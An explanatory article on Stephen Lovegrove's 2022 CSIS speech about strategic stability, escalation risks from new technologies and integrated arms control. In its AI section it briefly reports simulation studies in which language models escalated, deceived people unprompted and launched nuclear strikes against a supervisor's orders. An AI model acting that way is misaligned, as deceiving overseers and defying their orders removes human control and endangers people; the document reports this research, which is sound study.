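# Stephen Lovegrove's 2022 CSIS speech on strategic stability, arms control and emerging technologies

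## The speech of 27 July 2022 and its background

On 27 July 2022 Sir Stephen Lovegrove, then the United Kingdom's National Security Adviser, spoke about nuclear risk and arms control at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. He argued that the balance which had kept nuclear-armed rivals from war since the Cold War was in danger. Science and technology had created many more ways for a small crisis to become a large one, he said, including in space and cyberspace, and Russia's treaty violations and China's arms build-up had made matters worse. He proposed renewing deterrence and arms control together. He set out four principles for what he called "integrated arms control", which would cover many kinds of weapon and involve more countries, companies and technical experts. He mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) once, late in the speech, as a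 tool for verifying agreements.

The event page, CSIS's *The Future of Arms Control, Strategic Stability, and the Global Order* (2022), gives the time as 9:00 to 9:45 a.m., Washington time. In the transcript, which CSIS published under the same title, Lovegrove's phrase "March last year" refers to the Integrated Review, a statement of British security and foreign policy from March 2021. John Hamre, then president of CSIS, introduced him, and Seth Jones, a senior scholar there, asked him questions afterwards.

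### The speaker

Lovegrove was an investment banker before he joined the civil service in 2004. He was permanent secretary (the most senior official) at the Ministry of Defence from 2016 to 2021, and National Security Adviser from March 2021 until September 2022, seven weeks after the speech. A conference biography, UDT's *Sir Stephen Lovegrove GCMG, KCB*, describes him as instrumental in creating AUKUS, the 2021 defence partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. He reviewed Britain's approach to AUKUS in 2024 and has been the prime minister's special representative on it since April 2025.

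Ten months before the CSIS speech, on the morning after the three governments announced AUKUS, Lovegrove addressed the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank. Most of the address, published by the government as *Sir Stephen Lovegrove speech at the Council on Geostrategy*, concerned the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the health of Western alliances. He discussed technology briefly, endorsing the Integrated Review's judgement that it was transforming security and might spread dangerous weapons. He mentioned AI once, alongside cyber, as a field in which the AUKUS partners would work together. He also wanted the civil service to take more advice from outsiders, including technical experts. At CSIS, he similarly asked for companies and technologists to take part in arms control.

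Lovegrove returned to CSIS on 17 September 2026 for an event called *AUKUS at Five*. Two news reports, *不止中国，AUKUS还想针对俄罗斯？* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 观察者网 and *Британия предлагает США и Австралии направить пакт AUKUS против России* from the Azerbaijani outlet Vesti.az, relay his remarks from the Russian agency TASS. He said that British submarines would probably spend 99 per cent of their time in the North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the High North, and that it was artificial to treat the Indo-Pacific and the North Atlantic as separate theatres. Both outlets presented this as a British proposal to turn AUKUS against Russia, which goes further than the words they quote. Neither report includes any remarks by him about AI.

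### The occasion

Lovegrove opened with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which had begun on 24 February 2022 and had just passed its 150th day. He placed it in a series of Russian acts: the annexation of Crimea, the use of chemical and radiological weapons on British soil, and the treaty violations discussed below. He said the war was part of a contest over what would replace the post-Cold War order, and that this contest was unfolding as damaging weapons became more powerful and easier to get.

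Two diplomatic events shaped the timing of the speech. At the end of June, NATO leaders had met in Madrid and adopted a new Strategic Concept, which sets out the alliance's purpose and main tasks. Lovegrove took from it the aim of strategic stability and the immediate priority of "strategic risk reduction", meaning steps that make nuclear war by accident or misjudgement less likely. A review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) was due to open in New York on 1 August, five days after the speech. Under the NPT, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, the five recognised nuclear powers agree to pursue disarmament, and all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Members review the treaty about every five years, and the pandemic had delayed this conference from 2020.

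In his introduction, Hamre listed a possible seventh North Korean nuclear test, an Iranian declaration that Iran could now make a bomb, and President Putin's claim to have put Russian nuclear forces on alert, adding that Putin "didn't really do it". Lovegrove made a similar point when Jones questioned him, calling Russia's nuclear rhetoric extremely reckless but saying that Russian forces had not matched it with activity on the ground. He did not expect much from the review conference in New York, since he said most such conferences do not produce a document that everybody goes home and carries out.

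Boris Johnson had announced his resignation as prime minister on 7 July, and the Conservative Party was still choosing his successor when Lovegrove spoke. Lovegrove was therefore a civil servant representing an outgoing government, and it is safer to read his proposals as a direction for policy than as commitments any minister had made.

### Strategic stability, deterrence and arms control

Lovegrove traced his central idea to the 1950s and 1960s, when, he said, nuclear weapons had created a tension between strength and stability. Strength meant "having the speed, initiative, and surprise to ensure security", while stability meant that neither side had anything to gain from striking first. The two conflict because the speed and surprise that reassure one state are what its rival has most reason to fear, and a frightened rival may attack first.

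He named three thinkers who had worked on the problem, but none of their books. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the tension its clearest form in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in his analysis of what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In a simplified version, suppose that a state loses nothing in peace, F in a war it starts, and a larger amount, S, in a war its rival starts. If the state puts the chance of a rival attack at p, it loses p × S on average by waiting and F for certain by striking first. Waiting is better as long as p is smaller than F/S.

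The decision then depends on how much a first strike would reduce the attacker's own losses. If both sides' weapons can survive a surprise attack, the attacker suffers nearly as much as the victim, F/S is close to 1, and only near-certainty of an attack could justify striking first. F/S is small if a first strike could destroy most of the other side's weapons, and a modest suspicion is then enough. Each side also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which raises p for both. On this view, hidden submarines improve stability, and a weapon that could find and destroy them would reduce it, even if the state that held it did not want war.

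Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described conflict as climbing a ladder towards all-out war, an idea Lovegrove thought newer technologies had made obsolete. In a 1958 essay, the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that arms races in quality were less likely to end in war than races in numbers, because each new invention lets the competitors start again on fairly equal terms. His argument fits awkwardly with Lovegrove's worry in 2022, which was largely about races in quality.

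He drew on this history to define strategic stability as a balance that minimised the risk of nuclear conflict, achieved through deterrence and arms control.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Lovegrove assumed this definition and focused on "integrated deterrence", the combined use of political, diplomatic, economic and military means, tailored to the particular adversary and coordinated with allies. He also called for more attention, "arguably overdue", to deterrence by denial, which works by making an attack likely to fail. In practice this meant helping vulnerable states defend themselves. He recognised that arming more potential victims of aggression would spread weapons, so he turned to arms control as the means of keeping a necessary policy from ending in "inevitable proliferation".

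Lovegrove took a broad view of arms control, which he said had historically included both regimes that limited specific capabilities and talks between rivals about reducing risk. In this sense, a government can practise arms control through talks without signing anything. This mattered because he saw "no immediate prospect" of new agreements among all the major powers. Binding legal agreements remained his long-term goal, and he described the NPT and the conventions that ban chemical and biological weapons as still vital.

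Lovegrove was less precise about China. He spoke of its disdain for engaging with "any arms control agreements", but China belongs to the NPT and to both of those conventions. It has refused to negotiate limits on its own nuclear forces, and that refusal is what matters for the nuclear balance.

### The Integrated Review

Much of the speech's diagnosis had already appeared in the Integrated Review, which the Johnson government had published sixteen months earlier as *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021). The review covers the trends the government expected up to 2030 and provides a framework for policy up to 2025. Its main argument is that competition between states had become too intense for Britain to rely on defending the existing international system, so Britain would have to help shape a new one. Lovegrove explained at CSIS that the review was "integrated" because old boundaries,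 such as those between war and peace or between domestic and foreign policy, had blurred, and departments and allies therefore needed to work together.

The UK government had forecast in the Review that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, advanced conventional weapons and "novel military technologies" would make conflict more likely and more intense, and would challenge strategic stability. It expected cheap devices such as drones to erode the advantages of high-tech forces, and it thought the military use of space posed considerable risks to stability unless states managed it well. Lovegrove repeated all of these points in the speech. He also repeated, almost word for word, the Review's complaint that some nuclear states were developing new "warfighting" nuclear systems and working them into doctrine and political rhetoric to coerce others.

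The Review also promised a defence strategy for AI, which the Ministry of Defence published in June 2022 and which Lovegrove cites in his only remark on the subject. To reduce the risk of misinterpretation, the government undertook in the Review to promote dialogue among nuclear-armed states, and between them and states without nuclear weapons. It also raised the ceiling on Britain's own warhead stockpile, a decision that later complicated the government's advocacy. Lovegrove then extended the Review's idea of integration to arms control and gave it working principles.

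Jones asked whether the war in Ukraine had overtaken the Review. Lovegrove said he had reread it a couple of weeks earlier and still thought its basic prescription was correct, although war between states had returned at a time and with an intensity that the government had not anticipated. Lovegrove's assessment was a little generous to the Review, but it is relevant to interpreting the speech, whose argument about technology predates the invasion and does not depend on it.

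### Three treaties that fell apart

Lovegrove said that many long-standing agreements had "fallen apart as a result of Russian violations", and he named three. The record supports much of this, but he left out two American withdrawals.

In 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped the heavy equipment needed for a large surprise offensive. Between the Atlantic and the Urals each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The states exchanged data, inspected one another's bases and, in the first few years, destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. A revised version from 1999 replaced the limits on blocs with limits on individual countries, but NATO members declined to ratify it until Russia removed its troops from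 Georgia and Moldova. Russia complained that the old limits made no sense once former Warsaw Pact states had joined NATO. In December 2007 it suspended its participation, which the treaty did not provide for. The United States, Britain and other NATO members stopped sharing treaty data with Russia in 2011. No state had formally left the treaty when Lovegrove spoke; Russia withdrew in November 2023.

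The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which American officials later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile flew far enough to break the treaty, and countered that launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire cruise missiles. NATO's members endorsed the American finding in December 2018. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, citing the Russian breach, and left the treaty on 2 August 2019. President Trump and his officials had also cited China, which was not bound by the treaty and had built a large force of such missiles.

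The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, gave its members, 34 of them by 2020, the right to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory at short notice, with sensors of an agreed quality, and to obtain copies of the images. It did not limit weapons, but it let countries without spy satellites see what their neighbours' armies were doing. The United States announced its withdrawal in May 2020 and left that November. It complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the border with Georgia, and had refused a flight over a major military exercise in 2019. American officials also alleged that Russia was using its own flights to gather images of infrastructure for targeting. France, Germany and several other European governments shared the concern about Russian compliance but regretted the American decision and stayed in the treaty. Russia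 left in December 2021, saying the remaining members would not guarantee to keep their images from the United States. The treaty continued among the other 32 states.

Lovegrove's explanation matches the one Washington gave at the time for leaving the INF Treaty and Open Skies, and the evidence of Russian non-compliance is strong. But the United States chose to respond by leaving, while close allies who accepted the same facts about Open Skies chose to stay in that treaty. The Chinese missiles matter more for his wider argument. Better inspection and firmer responses might deal with a treaty partner that cheats, but not with a power that never joined, and by 2019 Washington was openly citing China's absence from the INF Treaty as a reason to leave it.

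## How new technologies could speed up escalation

Lovegrove's argument about technology begins with the escalation ladder that Kahn described in *On Escalation* (1965). Its 44 rungs rise through shows of force and conventional war. The model works only if each side can tell which rung the other has reached and has time to decide whether to match it, go higher or stop. In the CSIS transcript, Lovegrove described such escalation as "predictable linear processes" that governments could monitor and respond to.

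Lovegrove thought that new technology, competition in space and cyberspace, and hybrid warfare (the mixing of military force with cyber attacks, disinformation and other covert pressure) had created more ways for a crisis to escalate. He also thought rivals had become worse at reading one another. NATO and the Soviet Union had eventually reached a shared understanding of doctrine, meaning the rules by which each side would use its forces, but he found doctrine opaque in Moscow and Beijing, "let alone Pyongyang or Tehran". Together, these changes make it more likely that one government will take a step it considers minor and another will read it as the start of something much larger.

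Lovegrove used the term "escalation wormholes" for sudden failures of deterrence that lead straight to strategic conflict. News reports later repeated his wording. He credited the term to Rebecca Hersman and Heather Williams, the former and then-current directors of CSIS's Project on Nuclear Issues. Hersman alone wrote the article that develops the idea, though Williams read a draft and the article cites her work on arms control.

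### Hersman's three routes

Hersman (2020), in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, starts from the "stability-instability paradox", which the political scientist Glenn Snyder proposed in 1965. If two states both know that a nuclear war would ruin them, each may feel safe fighting at lower levels, because neither expects the other to escalate to nuclear war. The superpowers mostly fought through proxies and kept off each other's territory. Hersman doubts that those restraints still hold, since a state can now interfere deeply in its rival's politics and institutions without sending troops across a border. The risk of a strategic crisis could then rise even as the risk of conventional war falls.

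Hersman's first route to escalation is disinformation and other grey-zone attacks, which fall below the level of open armed conflict. A leader might act on a convincing forgery before anyone exposes it, or give in to public anger over a story they know is false. A flood of contradictory stories could also delay a decision until it is too late. Hersman worries in particular about campaigns that undermine public trust in the nuclear command system, because the attacker would not need to break into the system.

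Hersman's nearest example is the crisis of February 2019. After a bombing in Kashmir killed 40 Indian paramilitaries, India and Pakistan launched airstrikes against each other while false stories spread on WhatsApp and Facebook. Even basic facts were disputed, including whether India had shot down a Pakistani F-16. But the crisis is awkward evidence for a wormhole, because the fighting stopped. Hersman suggests that incompatible stories let both governments claim victory and back down. She thinks this may only have delayed a worse crisis, which is plausible but is a prediction.

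The second route involves regional nuclear powers. A small state may have too little territory, or too few hidden weapons, to absorb a first strike and still retaliate, so it has reason to use its weapons early. It may also take risks because it expects a great power to step in, as the United States did in 1999 when India and Pakistan fought over Kargil. American allies may likewise act more boldly because they count on American protection. North Korea's nuclear law, adopted later, in September 2022, fits Hersman's worry well. According to Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), it threatens pre-emptive nuclear war if the leadership judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is near. Much of this route concerns geography and alliances, and new technology matters mainly because better surveillance makes small arsenals easier to find.

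The third route is entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional weapons, sensors or command systems. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either kind of warhead, and an enemy could not easily tell which. Hersman adds an argument about sensors. During the Cold War, warning radars and satellites mostly served nuclear missions and operated from far away. Destroying one would have gained little in a conventional war and would have looked like the start of a nuclear one. Governments now use the same systems for both nuclear and conventional missions, partly to save money. New missiles that evade the old warning systems add to the pressure to combine the two, because the United States may need conventional surveillance to detect them.

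### A strike on a shared sensor

Suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, are fighting a conventional war at sea. A has a satellite that detects missile launches. It helps A's ships shoot down B's conventional missiles, and it would also give A early warning of a nuclear attack. B disables the satellite so that its conventional missiles can get through. A's leaders know only that they have lost part of their nuclear warning, and that B would have wanted this before a nuclear first strike.

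Some invented numbers show how far their suspicion might move. Before the strike, A's leaders put the chance that B is preparing a nuclear attack at 5 per cent. They think there is a 90 per cent chance that B would disable the satellite if it were preparing one, and a 30 per cent chance if it only wanted to win the conventional war. After the strike, the chance of a nuclear attack becomes:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.14

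One strike has nearly tripled the suspicion. A second, independent strike on a similar sensor would raise it to about 32 per cent. Under the rule drawn from Schelling earlier, A does better to wait only while this chance stays below F/S. If A believes that striking first would cut its losses by three quarters, F/S is 0.25, so after the second strike A would no longer do better to wait.

If the satellite had only provided nuclear warning, B would have had almost no conventional reason to strike it. If the chance of B striking it for conventional reasons were 1 per cent, a strike would put the probability of a nuclear attack at 83 per cent. A strike on a shared satellite is therefore weaker evidence of nuclear intent, but an ordinary military planner might well order one.

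Short of launching, A's leaders could put nuclear forces on alert, disperse missiles or give lower-ranking commanders authority to fire them. B would then have to interpret those moves. Hersman cites research suggesting that China might use nuclear weapons first, despite its pledge not to, if it mistook conventional American strikes for an attack on its nuclear forces. She doubts that governments can solve the problem by separating the systems again, because each mission now depends on the other. She would rather have senior leaders rehearse such crises and rivals discuss them in advance.

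### Lovegrove's four categories

Lovegrove did not work through a case like this. He sorted the dangers by who could obtain the weapons.

| Category | His examples |
|---|---|
| Cheap weapons that are spreading | Cyber weapons, low-tech drones, small arms and light weapons, chemical and biological capabilities |
| Advanced systems that only the most powerful states can develop | Cyber again, space-based systems, genetic weapons, nuclear-powered cruise missiles, directed-energy weapons, hypersonic glide vehicles |
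| New nuclear states | Nuclear weapons in the hands of "rogue states", which could set off a rush among their neighbours |
| New nuclear systems in existing arsenals | Novel nuclear technologies and "warfighting" weapons, with China's modernisation as the main case |

Lovegrove warned that advanced weapons could become common, citing cruise missiles as an example. According to the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank in London, only three states had dedicated land-attack cruise missiles in 2001. By the time of the speech, at least 23 countries and one non-state actor had access to them.

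These figures support his point about the spread of weapons, but neither they nor his list as a whole shows that escalation has become faster. Small arms are not a new technology, and a new nuclear state could be dangerous even with a bomb of 1950s design. Lovegrove said that the cheap weapons would "interact in unpredictable ways" with competition between major powers, but he did not explain how any particular weapon would turn a small conflict into a large one. The evidence varies considerably between technologies.

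### Cyber operations

Cyber is the only technology Lovegrove put in two categories, and researchers have directly tested its effects on nuclear decisions. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, distinguishes three ways a cyber operation could lead to nuclear use. A state might choose nuclear use as part of its strategy (deliberate escalation), a conventional war might push it into a nuclear decision neither side had planned (inadvertent escalation), or a weapon might go off without anyone deciding to use it (accident).

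Schneider argues that which of these is most likely depends on the shape of the network connecting sensors, weapons and commanders. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but an attacker confident of disabling a hub may be tempted to strike first. A network of many small nodes survives attack better, but if it also mixes nuclear and conventional work, it may become complicated enough to cause accidents. Modern warning networks have features of both, with many sensors feeding a few data centres. This qualifies the satellite example, because a state with dozens of overlapping sensors has less to fear from losing one or two and more to fear from an attack on the place where it combines their data. Schneider considers data corruption the most dangerous kind of attack, since officers may stop trusting anything on their screens or keep trusting all of it.

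Her article is theoretical and takes its data from an earlier war game, which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) describe in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*. They ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, in places including the US Naval War College, Harvard, Norway and Argentina. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario the neighbour stirred up an uprising and seized a border region. In the second it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

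The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. One group had a cyber weapon that could probably cut off the enemy's ability to launch nuclear weapons, one learned that the enemy had such a weapon against them, one faced both conditions, and one faced neither.

| Group | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
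| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent did in the second. Fear of being hacked did not lead teams to strike first. Many players in the group that was only vulnerable said it had held them back, in some cases because they doubted that their own weapons would work. In Schelling's terms, the vulnerability gave them reason to fear an attack but also made starting a war look less useful. Having the cyber weapon, by contrast, made a first strike look less risky. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams with only the cyber weapon used it, often as part of a wider plan to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces. About 30 per cent of the teams without the weapon planned a cyber attack anyway.

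Vulnerability did lead some teams to give launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or automated systems, which makes an accident more likely.

The game has clear limits. The 115 teams were split into four groups, so 21 per cent of a group is only about six teams. Nobody played the enemy, so nobody responded to the teams' plans, and the researchers deliberately gave the cyber weapon more power than a real one would probably have. The results still count against a simple version of Lovegrove's claim, in which uncertainty about new technology causes the jump. Overconfidence looks at least as dangerous. In *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a 2026 podcast interview with Texas National Security Review, Schneider said that she had first expected uncertainty to be the main path to war but had changed her mind. She also called deliberate escalation the most likely path, judging by the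 historical record, although she gives more weight to inadvertent and accidental use in her article.

### Hypersonic weapons

Hypersonic glide vehicles ride a rocket into space, re-enter the atmosphere early, then glide and manoeuvre to their targets at more than five times the speed of sound. *Hypersonic Glide Vehicles*, a 2024 brief by Fetter, Thies and Mizin for the Deep Cuts Commission, an arms control group, finds that the speed itself matters little, despite concern that it leaves less time to react. Over 6,000 kilometres, a glide vehicle takes about 19 minutes and an ordinary ballistic warhead takes 25. A ballistic missile on a flatter path would arrive two to four minutes before the glide vehicle, and nuclear states have lived with that possibility for decades.

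A glider can still shorten the time for a decision, because it flies low and ground radar detects it late. The brief examines a Russian attack on the American missile base at Minot in North Dakota. American doctrine requires both satellites and radar to confirm an attack before the president can launch the missiles based there. Radar would confirm a ballistic warhead 9 minutes after launch, leaving 14 minutes to decide, but would confirm a glider only after 18 minutes, leaving 2. However, Russia would need hundreds of gliders to threaten all 400 American missile silos, and the United States could rely on two different satellite systems instead of radar.

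Fetter and colleagues are more concerned about target ambiguity. A defender can calculate where a ballistic warhead will land, but not where a glider will. A country that sees a glider coming during a conventional war might think it is heading for a command post or a warning radar when its real target is an airfield, and might fire its own missiles before finding out. The high price of gliders adds to the danger, since the defender may assume that nobody would use one on a minor target. This kind of misjudgement is close to what Lovegrove had in mind. But Fetter and colleagues also think that gliders do not threaten the survival of nuclear forces and may even improve stability, because they can get past missile defences, which makes retaliation more certain.

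In a chapter of *On the Horizon* (2025), a later CSIS collection by Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, the US Navy analyst Alvina Ahmed is sceptical about Russia's new missiles for a different reason. She concludes that three of them, used in Ukraine with conventional warheads, offered no significant tactical advantage. Some analysts do not count one of the three, the Oreshnik, as new, because it derives from an older Russian missile. Ahmed's findings contradict much of Russia's publicity, but they are less relevant to Lovegrove's example because none of the three is a glide vehicle. A missile that achieves little on the battlefield can also still frighten a government that does not know where it will land.

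### China's warheads

Lovegrove gave no figures for China's arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated it at about 350 warheads in January 2022 and about 600 in January 2025. In a December 2025 report, the US Defense Department put the total in the low 600s through 2024 and still expected more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2025, Russia had about 4,300 warheads in its military stockpile and the United States had about 3,700.

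China's nuclear force is growing fast, but the effect on escalation is less clear than Lovegrove implied. By Schelling's reasoning, a larger and better-hidden Chinese force could make both sides less tempted to strike first. The mixing of nuclear and conventional roles is a stronger reason for concern. Hersman points out that China has given its submarines, missiles and space systems both roles, which creates the conditions for the misreading described above whether China has 350 warheads or 1,000.

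### Artificial intelligence

AI is absent from Lovegrove's list of dangers, although the list includes genetic and directed-energy weapons.

Hersman describes three dangers from AI. Deepfakes, which are realistic forgeries of audio or video, could mislead leaders or turn the public against them. AI could also aim propaganda or blackmail at particular people, such as military families, communities near sensitive sites or arms inspectors. It could also help sensors find an enemy's forces faster and more precisely, which strengthens the case for attacking those sensors early. Williams, whom Lovegrove credited alongside Hersman, took a more hopeful view in a 2021 article with Jessica Cox on how AI could strengthen nuclear stability.

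*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two sets of experiments, conducted since the speech, in which AI models made decisions in simulated crises. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, act as national decision-makers who could negotiate, trade, launch cyber attacks or use nuclear weapons, while another model described the consequences. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results with twelve newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and found that better reasoning did not remove the problem. Models in their simulations took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being instructed to, and launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's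 orders.

Developers have since replaced all of these models with much more capable ones, and choices in a text simulation may not carry over to a real command system. In the experiments, the AI also makes the decision itself, whereas Hersman is mostly concerned with AI that shapes what human leaders see and believe. Leaders' fears could still lead them to hand the decision to a machine, as some human teams in the cyber war game chose to automate nuclear launch when they feared that an enemy could cut their communications. Schneider said in the podcast interview that current AI products tend to make people confident in what they are told, and that confidence was what made her players most aggressive, but she has not yet tested whether AI increases aggression in this way.

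## The proposal for integrated arms control and its record

Lovegrove complained that the surviving arms control agreements suited "a world that no longer exists". They cover new technology unevenly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, applied to Russia's Avangard glide vehicle, which is carried by a long-range missile. It had no rules for Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo. Many agreements also depend on distinguishing civilian from military equipment. As Raju explains in *Space security governance* (2026), a spacecraft with a robotic arm could either clear debris or damage a rival's satellite.

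Negotiators designed the main nuclear limits for two superpowers, so those limits leave out China. Export control lists, which name the goods that companies need a licence to sell abroad, lag behind the technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps such lists for conventional arms and dual-use goods, changes them by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block changes. Lovegrove also worried about disinformation, since an inspector's finding does little good if much of the world thinks it is forged. He dismissed the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 2021 but which no nuclear-armed state has joined, saying it did not address the obstacles to disarmament.

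### Risk reduction alongside deterrence

Lovegrove put risk reduction first because he expected no new treaties soon. He called arms control and deterrence two sides of one coin. When Jones asked about deterrence, Lovegrove praised President Biden's restraint in response to Russian nuclear rhetoric and said that Western communications should be "measured, predictable, and sensible". In the same answer, he welcomed rearmament in Germany, Japan and elsewhere.

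Integrated deterrence can conflict with the aim of preventing escalation. It lets a government answer a military threat with sanctions, a cyber operation or a troop deployment. That flexibility may deter an attacker, but it also makes the response harder to predict, and Lovegrove had begun the speech by warning about unpredictable escalation.

The conflict is clearer in missile defence. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield, now called Golden Dome, against missiles from any adversary, including China and Russia. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which would be the first weapons any state has openly deployed there. This is deterrence by denial on a very large scale, though Lovegrove had vulnerable states in mind. In Schelling's terms, a shield that could stop a weakened retaliation would lower F/S and make a first strike more tempting. A Russian official said the project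 ended the prospect of cutting offensive weapons. Raju is more cautious, because China and Russia were modernising their forces anyway and many experts doubt that the interceptors would work. She still expects the project to make arms control talks harder.

### Regulating behaviour

Lovegrove wanted governments to focus on what states do with their weapons. Rivals that cannot agree on weapon numbers may still agree that certain acts are unacceptable, and a breach is then a clear warning.

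Lovegrove commended the American promise of April 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which launch from Earth and strike a satellite. The United States, Russia, China and India have all carried out such tests. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a Russian test in November 2021 created more than 1,800 trackable pieces of debris. More than 2,500 pieces from a Chinese test in 2007 were still in orbit 18 years later. Such debris could disable a warning satellite at a tense moment, so fewer tests should mean fewer false alarms.

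Britain had not yet joined the US pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests when Lovegrove praised it. It joined in October 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). By January 2025, 37 countries had followed the United States, far fewer than the 155 that SpaceNews reported had voted for a supporting UN resolution in December 2022. Russia and China voted against the resolution, India abstained, and none of the three had joined the pledge by January 2025.

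The norm binds only countries willing to accept it, and three of the four that have conducted these tests stayed out. The lack of verification matters less, because a destructive test is hard to hide when others can track the debris and trace the launch to the country responsible. The greater weakness is how little the promise covers. Countries can still develop the missiles and even fire them in a war, and the promise does not restrict jamming or cyber attacks. The Secure World Foundation also thinks the missiles have limited military use, which would make giving them up a fairly small sacrifice.

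Military rivalry in space has grown regardless. The Pentagon has acknowledged having space weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026), and Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026) reports tests by both countries. When the Lowy Institute published *Golden Dome* in October 2026, the United States had refrained from destroying satellites since 2008, but Congress has never made this restraint law. At the UN in 2025, only the United States and Israel voted against the annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The United States objected that the resolution mentioned a Russian and Chinese draft treaty that Washington considers a failure.

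Lovegrove hoped to extend the approach to cyberspace. He cited the attorney general's proposal that countries work together to define which cyber operations are unlawful in peacetime, such as disrupting supplies of essential medicines. Cyberspace lacks the main advantage of the anti-satellite case, because the victim of a cyber attack may not know for months who was responsible.

### Widening the conversation

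Lovegrove said the major powers could not negotiate strategic stability alone. He wanted many more countries involved, along with the companies and technologists who understand dual-use technology and help set its standards. The case for including companies is strongest in space, where they own many of the satellites that a war would endanger. By January 2025, 54 companies from 17 countries had signed a statement supporting the ban on destructive tests.

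Governments have been less welcoming to outsiders. A UN working group on preventing an arms race in space closed part of its first session in April 2025 because states could not agree on admitting them. In July, states agreed to admit non-governmental bodies if no state objected, so a single government can still exclude a company or an expert.

Lovegrove was right to expect little from the NPT review conference in August 2022. Russia blocked the final document over references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The next conference also failed, in May 2026, as Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. The conference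 president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft forward for adoption, because he saw that there was no consensus. It was the third failure in a row, after 2015 and 2022, and the members will not hold another review conference until 2031.

The treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026), and they work by consensus, so including more states in the talks also gives more states a veto. The smaller states had some influence. Most members support the treaty banning nuclear tests, and they defeated an American attempt to remove language in its favour. But the five recognised nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. Flatoff and Kimball describe many states without nuclear weapons pressing for more, so the conference in New York went no further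 because the five did not consent.

### Starting with dialogue

Lovegrove believed talks had value even if they produced no agreement. Cold War negotiations had taught each side how the other thought about its forces, which made a nuclear war by miscalculation less likely. He said Western governments had no such foundation with China, and he supported Biden's proposal for talks.

American and Chinese officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, for the first time in nearly five years. China suspended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. China could start or stop the talks with little sacrifice, so suspending them was a convenient way to protest the sales.

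The United States and China still reached a small agreement in November 2024, when Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to check this, and the statement covers only the final decision. Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise in a paper they submitted to the 2022 NPT conference, within days of Lovegrove's speech. They promised human control over the steps that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. The difference matters because a leader could keep full formal control while relying on a machine's mistaken warning.

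Contacts between China and the United States increased in 2026. After a summit in Washington in September, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications and to set up a channel for incidents involving AI, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss avoiding miscalculation, according to the Chinese defence ministry in the Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). They met again in Shanghai later that month to review safety rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

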